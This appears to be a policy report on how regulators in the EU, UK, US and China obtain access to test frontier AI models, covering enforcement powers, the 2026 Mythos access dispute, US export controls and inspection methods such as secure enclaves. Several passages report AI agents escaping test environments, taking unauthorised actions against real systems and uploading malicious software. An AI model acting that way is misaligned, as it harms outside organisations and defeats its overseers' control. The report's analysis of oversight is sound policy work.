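If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. The resignation would leave the office without its contact in Europe, though the warning would come from someone who had seen the documents.

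### From an information request to a fine

The AI Office normally starts with informal talks. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's preferred first tool. The Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer for its technical documentation and anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer complies. The Commission must state the request's purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. The developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for any false or missing information.

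If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can issue one by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which lets testers send queries over a network, and access to source code.

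*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, interprets this power broadly. Access may include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It may extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the developer could learn which dangers the officials suspected, or train its next model to pass the same tests.

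The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months, which could make appointments difficult because many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

These rules don't require developers to move the weights to Europe. Each decision must specify the technical means and conditions of access, so the Commission could let its testers work remotely on a model that stays in Texas. Articles 91 to 93 also don't allow officials to enter the developer's offices, so someone at the company has to open the connection.

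Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer its own remedies, which the Commission can make binding. In urgent cases, the July regulation allows an interim order that keeps a model off the EU market before formal proceedings begin, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

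The Act describes these measures as "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses them. It has had this power since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds:

- breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models
- ignoring an information request, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failing to carry out a requested measure
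- refusing access for an evaluation

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million. The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The company has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

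A developer can be fined for refusing access to its model even if the model is safe. This gives the AI Office considerable formal power, but it has few staff to use it. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people.

### The requests of August 2026

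The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce such requests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office asked how providers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission separately pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data.

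In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the office sent further questions to providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. His firm represents AI providers before the office, so he has seen the process from their side and has an interest in it. He found the office very cooperative before August. He thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for meeting the Act's duties, or found another way to comply.

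Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, explained in October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. The requests produce written answers from the companies under examination. The AI Office can check those answers against documents it already holds, but it would have to examine a test environment to find out whether it is secure.

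### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use a model internally for months before they release it, and may never release it. The most capable model in existence could therefore be one that no customer can buy. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such a model, and several of its provisions support different answers.

Article 2(6) excludes AI models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release, except real-world testing. The law's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release (Recital 97).

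*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) tries to reconcile these provisions by dividing a model's life at the point when the company starts using it for its own work. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour. Before that point, Article 2(8) keeps training and testing outside the Act. Afterwards, the Act applies unless the company built and uses the model only for scientific research. On this reading, the Act would cover an unreleased model that screens job applicants or writes legal documents for its developer.

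Pistillo's argument relies partly on the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", and on the rule about foreign systems whose output people in the EU use. Both provisions are about AI systems, meaning products built around a model. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market, and Apollo Research acknowledges that this leaves some uncertainty.

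The words "in the Union" also matter, because the argument for EU authority is much stronger if staff in a Paris office use the unreleased model as well as the engineers in Texas. A developer could avoid the question by denying its European staff access.

Another part of recital 97, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives some support to each side. It exempts a company's own model from the duties on models if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's invoices would be exempt, but one that writes most of the code for its public chatbot might not be. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

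The Commission told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That reading is convincing for a model that the developer later sells in Europe. The AI Office could then ask how the developer secured the model during training, and fine it for a misleading answer. The reading is much less convincing for a model that the company keeps in Texas and never sells in Europe, because the market ground applies only to models placed on the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing, since the Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale.

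### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The dispute became practical in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. Euronews reported on 14 October 2026, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin, who relied on Euronews and had not confirmed the account independently, writes that the companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies in public. The European Commission records that the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

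Lawyers who doubt the office's authority point to the exemption for testing. MLex (2026) notes that this exemption does not cover real-world testing, but that nobody knows how it applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test. If the Texas developer's model broke into the French hospital's servers during such a test, the hospital could argue that the test had become a real-world one. The developer could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that it never intended the model to attack a hospital.

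The developer's reply fits the wording better. Oddly, though, it would mean the Act covers a company that planned a careful trial on real systems but not one whose containment failed.

The AI Office may not need to settle this to continue its inquiry. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, and the office can ask how they secure and test those models. If either company later released the model that escaped, the Commission's lifecycle argument would cover that model too. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier incident in May, which suggests that the Commission does not consider everything that happens during testing exempt.

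A withdrawal order would achieve little against a model that nobody sells. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also points out that a company can say it has shut down the model involved and switched to another. He suggests that regulators specify what they may require after an incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers are sufficient but the AI Office needs more staff and political support.

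### The UK's agreements

The British government set up AISI inside its technology ministry in November 2023. The institute has no statutory basis and cannot compel companies to act. In July 2024 the government promised to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Instead, it signed memoranda of understanding with several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. These are statements of intent, and a company can withdraw without breaking the law.

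An advantage of voluntary access over the EU's powers is that AISI can examine a model before release without first proving that the law covers it. But the developer decides which models to offer, how long the testers get and which safeguards to remove. A company with something to hide could delay access until the launch, and AISI could not threaten it with a penalty.

Testing also brings risks for the institute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across ten test runs, AISI recorded 19 events in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A regulator that demands full access to a model therefore needs its own secure test environments.

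Other British regulators have compulsory powers, but for narrower purposes. The Information Commissioner can demand records from companies that process personal data, inspect how they do it, and fine them up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In October 2023 it threatened to stop Snap from offering its My AI chatbot because Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks, especially for children. It closed the case in 2024 after Snap produced a better assessment. The Commissioner could not have used this power to find out whether the chatbot's model helped people attack computer networks.

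### Federal testing and state laws in the United States

CAISI started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Like the UK's AISI, it depended on the companies' consent, and by the end of 2025 Congress had passed no law to make testing compulsory.

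CAISI does not need a developer's consent to evaluate a model whose weights are published. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, which its staff had downloaded and run themselves. The American agency could therefore examine a Chinese model in more depth than an American model whose developer refused access. But it could not learn from the weights how DeepSeek had trained the models or what the company's own tests had found.

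The US government has other ways to compel a company. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The FTC can require companies to answer detailed questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It did so in September 2025, when it asked OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and four others how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The Commerce Department can use export controls to cut off access to a model, as it did in June 2026, but this does not give it the power to inspect the model.

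California has gone further than Congress with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

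Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 expressly covers internal use. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The state therefore learns about models that no customer has seen. But the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the state no right to test the models.

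The duty to report incidents is narrow too. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it as a loss of control. It might have to report it if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that SB 53 and the EU's rules define reportable harms differently and that neither requires companies to report near misses.

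New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Also in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to comply until a court or Congress intervenes.

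Several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are headquartered in California, which gives the state a strong territorial claim over them. Its claim over the Texas developer would be weaker and would depend on the business the company does in California.

### Registration in China

China has the clearest power to act before release, because its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and registration before launch. A company tests its own model and applies through the provincial internet regulator, which reviews the application before the national regulator decides. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

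A technical standard issued in 2024 specifies the tests. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The company must also check samples of its training data for illegal content.

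The regulator can also inspect a service after it launches. Article 19 of the rules requires companies to cooperate with inspections, explain the sources, size and labelling of their training data and how their algorithms work, and provide technical help and data. A company that refuses to correct a violation can lose the right to offer its service.

Most of the 31 risks in the standard concern a model's output, starting with content that threatens state power or the socialist system. The list also includes discrimination, breaches of privacy and unfair commercial practices. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that a model could not help with a cyberattack or evade human control.

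China's 2023 rules cover only public services, so its registration system misses unreleased models, which the EU also struggles to reach. Chinese authorities can question domestic companies in other ways, including through the national security and data laws, but a foreign government could not rely on the registration file to learn what Chinese laboratories have built but not released.

### Twenty countries without a frontier developer

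Most governments have to deal with models built by companies they cannot license or tax. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, and called them AI middle powers. They classed a jurisdiction as a middle power if no developer based there had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. France and Canada were borderline because of Mistral and Cohere, but both companies fell below the threshold. The researchers looked for rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

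The study found that 16 of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but that only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions covered uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities would usually have to wait for someone to misuse a system before acting. Eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in every area, but only five had more than one in each.

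Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Several have set up bodies that can study models, but almost none can act on what they find. Institutes like Britain's are therefore much more common than regulators with the AI Office's powers.

The figures describe laws and policies as of 30 July 2026, and the study is a working paper. Counting provisions also gives a strict law the same weight as a minor one. The AI Act has far more influence on developers than a single entry in a dataset suggests. A voluntary agreement with a well-staffed institute may also reveal more about a model than a binding duty that nobody enforces.

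Anton Leicht, whose work the study discusses, doubts that these governments should try to regulate developers. He argues that they have too little influence over American companies, would face resistance from the US government, and would do better to govern how people use AI at home. A health ministry needs no foreign cooperation to decide which models its hospitals may use. But unless it could test the models itself, it would have to rely on the developer's word or a foreign institute's findings.

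## Why legal power and actual access come apart

A foreign institute can report only on models it has been able to test, and in 2026 a government's legal powers were a poor predictor of that access. The UK's AISI, which cannot compel companies, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the month the company announced it. The EU had the AI Act but waited five months before one of its agencies could test a later version. During those months, the US government used a disputed reading of its export law to cut off access to two models, and customers everywhere lost them.

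### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic gave it to a small group of mostly American companies through its Project Glasswing programme, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

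AISI also received the model and published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In some tests, the model had to break into a practice system and find hidden text. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

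The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. In May AISI reported that a newer version had finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10.

By 11 May, the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to the model, according to Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the hearing that the model had significant capabilities, although her office could not test it. She noted that Anthropic would come under the office's enforcement powers on 2 August.

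Even those powers might not have covered Mythos Preview, because the AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and almost nobody in the EU had access to this one before June.

OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, made the offer in writing in May, as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI also offered the model to European companies and governments, along with briefings from its engineers. The offer had an obvious commercial advantage, since European officials were publicly complaining about OpenAI's main rival. Both companies faced the same EU law, so the law cannot explain why only OpenAI offered access.

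Anthropic's reluctance has two plausible explanations. Schaefer reported that the White House opposed wider sharing of Mythos on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks or bureaucratic delay. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said that AISI had a proven record.

Anthropic changed its position after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, and offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a place in Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU body with access. CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* reported that on 2 June the company announced it was adding 150 organisations in about 15 countries. But ENISA could not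 use the model because the two sides had not yet agreed on how to keep it secure.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for Glasswing partners. The company received the Commerce Department's order three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time.

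The department normally controls exports through published rules about which goods, software and technology need a licence. It can also require a single company to get a licence for particular exports by sending it what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter binds only that company, and the department can send it without a public consultation.

The letter to Anthropic cited two powers. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

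Mayer Brown doubted that these powers applied, partly because the letter treated remote access as an export. The department had also never before controlled a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter did not identify one. The letter also relied on a rule about particular countries to require a licence for foreigners from every country. But the firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing a risk.

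A control on weights alone would have had a much smaller effect. It could have stopped Anthropic from sending a copy of the model to a new data centre abroad, but the company could have kept answering a French hospital's prompts from servers in the United States.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, a company that gives a foreigner access to controlled technology or source code is making an export, even if this happens in an American office. For example, an employer may need a licence to let an Indian engineer in Texas read controlled source code, but would not need one for an American colleague. The Commerce Department applied the same distinction between foreigners and Americans to people who were only typing questions into a model.

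Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address or a payment card suggests where someone lives, but it doesn't show their citizenship. Many requests also come from businesses on behalf of their own staff and customers, whom Anthropic cannot identify. If it had guessed, it would have broken the order each time it mistook a foreigner for an American. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not bar Americans in the United States from using them.

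### How the controls ended

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. CAISI, the US testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers found them extraordinarily strong.

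On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored the model for a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

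Anthropic published four commitments to the US government, some of which continued existing work:

- It will let officials test models before release if they significantly advance abilities that matter for national security, and will let them test the safeguards too.
- It will tell the government promptly about serious ways around its safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
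- It will work with other companies and the government on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

None of these commitments concerns users' nationality. Axios wrote in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the department's concerns, especially about foreigners' access. The first commitment also lets officials examine models, a right the letter had not given them.

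The government also restricted a model without any public order. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. OpenAI described this as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a process for future releases.

### Where European access stands

The June order interrupted ENISA's talks with Anthropic less than two weeks after the company's offer. Anthropic would have needed a US licence to give the agency's European staff access to Mythos 5. After the controls ended, it was still coordinating with the US government about its international partners. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to "effective access" and promised to intensify the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

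The Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, as The New Indian Express reported in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The export controls were in force for only 18 days of the more than three months that ENISA waited. Much of the delay came from disagreement about what kind of access ENISA should have, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

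ENISA may use Mythos only for defence, and it did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to approved partners on 1 September. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and it got access through a company programme that includes about 200 organisations, among them NATO, rather than through a formal evaluation by the AI Office. The Next Web noted in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* that it was unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem.

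Britain's position weakened in the same month. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable US organisations had received it, according to a *Financial Times* report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no reason, and UK officials feared that American AI developers were becoming more protectionist. The British government replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

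On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. If the reports were correct, this would be the second time in a month that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI. The British government had no law it could use to require access.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had expected something like this. He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. It could therefore see a network of foreign institutes that depend on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew the opposite policy lesson and wants governments to make independent safety testing compulsory.

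### Was the June order a "kill switch"?

European politicians began calling the June order a "kill switch" within hours. Philippe Latombe, the French MP who had challenged the EU-US data agreement in court, said it disproved the claim that the US government would never order a general disruption of digital services against Europe. Bruno Retailleau, a French conservative, warned that other countries could unplug a dependent nation overnight. The Commission's spokesman was more restrained but also said the order showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

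Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, agrees that Europe depends on American models but doubts that the United States was aiming at Europe. He cites press reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. If they then wanted to compel a complete withdrawal, US law gave them few quick ways to do it:

- The president could declare a national emergency and use economic sanctions powers, but the threat would have to come largely from abroad. An exemption for informational materials might also protect a service that produces text.
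- The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them withdraw a product.
- No US agency can recall AI software in the way that the Food and Drug Administration can act against an unsafe medicine.

Christakis thinks access was restricted by nationality because export controls, which apply to foreigners, were available at once. The United States drew a similar line in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption but let people use it freely at home. Christakis still considers nationality a poor way to identify dangerous users, because the restriction shut out a French expert defending a power grid and did not apply to an American criminal.

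The way the controls ended mostly supports Christakis. Anthropic improved its safeguards, and foreigners got Fable 5 back without any announced check on nationality. But American organisations got Mythos 5 back before partners abroad. Christakis also acknowledges that his account of what officials wanted depends on press reports.

Latombe's claim about American power does not depend on why the US government acted. The government removed two models from the European market in one evening. Americans lost them too only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. If developers start verifying citizenship, a similar order in the future could cut off Europeans while Americans keep access, which is much closer to what Latombe feared.

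### What produced access

The table compares the main attempts to examine these models. The causes in the last column are partly inferred, because the companies and governments disclosed little about their reasons.

| Who wanted access, and to what | Power to demand it | Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos Preview | None | Tested it in April | Company consent, helped by AISI's experience |
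| European Commission, Mythos Preview | Not enforceable before August, and doubtful for this model | Meetings only | No company consent; reported White House opposition |
| CAISI, Fable 5's safeguards | None to inspect, but its department controlled the licence | Tested them by the end of June | Company consent, under pressure from the order |
| ENISA, GPT-6 Astra | None of its own | Access within about a week | Company consent |
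| ENISA, Mythos 5 | None of its own | Access in September | Company consent, after talks on security and the end of US controls |
| AISI, Mythos 5.1 | None | No access before release | No company consent, for unknown reasons |

Every successful case required the company's consent. The US government could override that consent by forbidding access, as it did for 18 days in June. Companies also seem to have considered the government's wishes when no order was in force.

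The effect of market leverage is harder to judge. Anthropic sells other models in the EU, and the Commission had said it would secure access to Mythos if needed once the AI Office's powers began. ENISA received the model about five weeks after those powers began, but Anthropic had made its offer two months before they did. The Commission has not said whether the pressure made any difference. OpenAI's much faster cooperation suggests that a company's own strategy mattered more.

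Security concerns could delay access even when the company was willing to grant it. A source told Agence Europe that in early June the remaining question was how to guarantee "secure access" on the European side (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Published accounts of the talks mention secure arrangements for ENISA but not security clearances for individual officials, so it is unclear whether clearances played a part. The Commission and its research centre are building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which might shorten the next negotiation.

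Companies are more willing to share a model with a government that has technical staff, and those staff enable the government to learn from it. AISI had been building cybersecurity tests since 2023, so it could use Mythos Preview immediately. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the office's powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. They had to cover biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks. In reply to a separate parliamentary question, the Commission said that most of the AI safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

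But a strong team does not guarantee access. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, believes AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, yet AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

A regulator without access depends on what companies choose to disclose. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead member on AI, complained in July that the EU had learned from a corporate blog about an OpenAI agent breaking into another company's systems. Anthropic also disclosed on 9 September that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a misconfigured test and uploaded a malicious software package. The next day, the Commission announced ENISA's access to the model.

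### What data location contributed

Where data was stored had little visible influence on either dispute. The reported obstacles in the Mythos talks were the terms of access, security and American opposition, not localisation laws or transfer restrictions. The EU's planned testing platform would give officials a secure place to work in Europe, but they would still depend on developers to provide models for testing there unless the AI Office successfully used its powers.

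The June order depended on nationality, so it covered a French engineer in Texas as well as one in Paris. Customers who had paid to keep their prompts in Frankfurt lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, including those who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The developer's location mattered far more than where the data was stored, because Anthropic's managers and main operations are in the United States and the company had to obey the order at once.

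Data rules could have more effect on the safeguards themselves. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It admitted that this policy harmed its relations with customers. A law requiring immediate deletion would make those investigations much harder.

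## Inspecting a model without moving protected data

Even when a developer and a government agree on an inspection, each may hold something it cannot hand over. The Texas developer will not want to send its weights abroad, for fear of theft. A French hospital may be unable to send patients' prompts to Texas, and a security agency may not want the developer to read its test questions. Inspectors' four main options are to query the model remotely, visit the developer, run the test inside a secure enclave, or rely on a summary report by someone else who has tested the model.

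### Remote queries

Before a remote test, the developer and the inspectors agree on the model version, the safeguards to switch off and the number of queries. The developer then opens a private interface to the model, keeping the weights on its own machines. The inspectors send prompts over the network and grade the answers on their own computers.

The inspectors learn how the model responds to their prompts, but not whether customers use the same model or what the developer found in its own tests. The developer also receives every prompt in readable form. If the prompts describe real French patients, the authority has transferred personal data to the United States. It can avoid this by inventing patients, though invented records may not have the abbreviations and gaps that make real ones hard to interpret.

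Leaked questions can also spoil later tests, because a model trained on them may score well without having the ability being tested. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the prompts, and the European Commission can order the developer to turn off logging. Either way, the inspectors have to trust the developer to comply and to avoid accidents.

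### Inspectors at the developer's site

In an on-site inspection, officials ask for records, question staff and run tests on the company's own machines, much as American inspectors read Chinese audit papers in Hong Kong. This gives them the best evidence about the company's conduct, because they can compare a published test result with the original logs, or find out who decided to stop testing and why. They may still miss a model or an incident that the company does not mention, although a cloud company's billing records might expose a hidden training run. Foreign officials need the consent of the country they visit.

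Travelling to Texas only partly solves the transfer problem. The EDPB's reasoning about employees on business trips implies that a French inspector who opens the hospital's prompts on a work laptop there makes no transfer if nobody outside the authority can read them. But if the inspector types a prompt into the developer's computer, the developer receives it.

In October 2026 Hungary's government published an informal discussion paper that calls for a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts to be placed inside AI laboratories. According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, the experts could take part in development and testing, assess risks, and slow or stop work on models they considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, promoted the idea before a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made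 similar suggestions, but that companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

Such a team would see models well before release, when the AI Office's authority is most doubtful. But the AI Act does not let officials enter a developer's offices, let alone stop a training run, so the EU would need the companies' consent or a new law, perhaps one that made the team's presence a condition of selling in Europe. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing and a possible international oversight body. A power to halt development would go considerably further than those proposals.

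Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that even inspectors with full access may not notice where a company has made a judgement call. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes because it assumed the model could have done the tasks. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25. Its score is 65% by OpenAI's method but 40% if refusals count as failures. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices, and to have developers explain each choice.

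### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation without letting the computer's owner read the data inside. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that examined the memory would find only scrambled data.

The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which changes if anyone alters the software. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine chip. If the software is public, each side can build its own copy, compute the expected fingerprint and check it against the chip's before releasing any data.

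Trask and colleagues describe a test with these steps:

1. One side rents an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special privileges.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint.
3. If necessary, each side uploads a fake version of its model or test, so that the other can write compatible code.
4. The developer uploads its weights and the inspectors upload their prompts, through encrypted connections. Each side also uploads the code it wants to run.
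5. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. It may black out trade secrets if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The inspectors learn how the model answered, and the fingerprint is strong evidence that the agreed software ran. But they do not learn whether the developer sells customers the same model. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which includes a prototype on AWS hardware, proposes that the enclave publish signed results in a public registry so that users could check that they were talking to a model that had passed. Inspectors would still need other evidence about the company's conduct, because an enclave contains only what the two sides upload.

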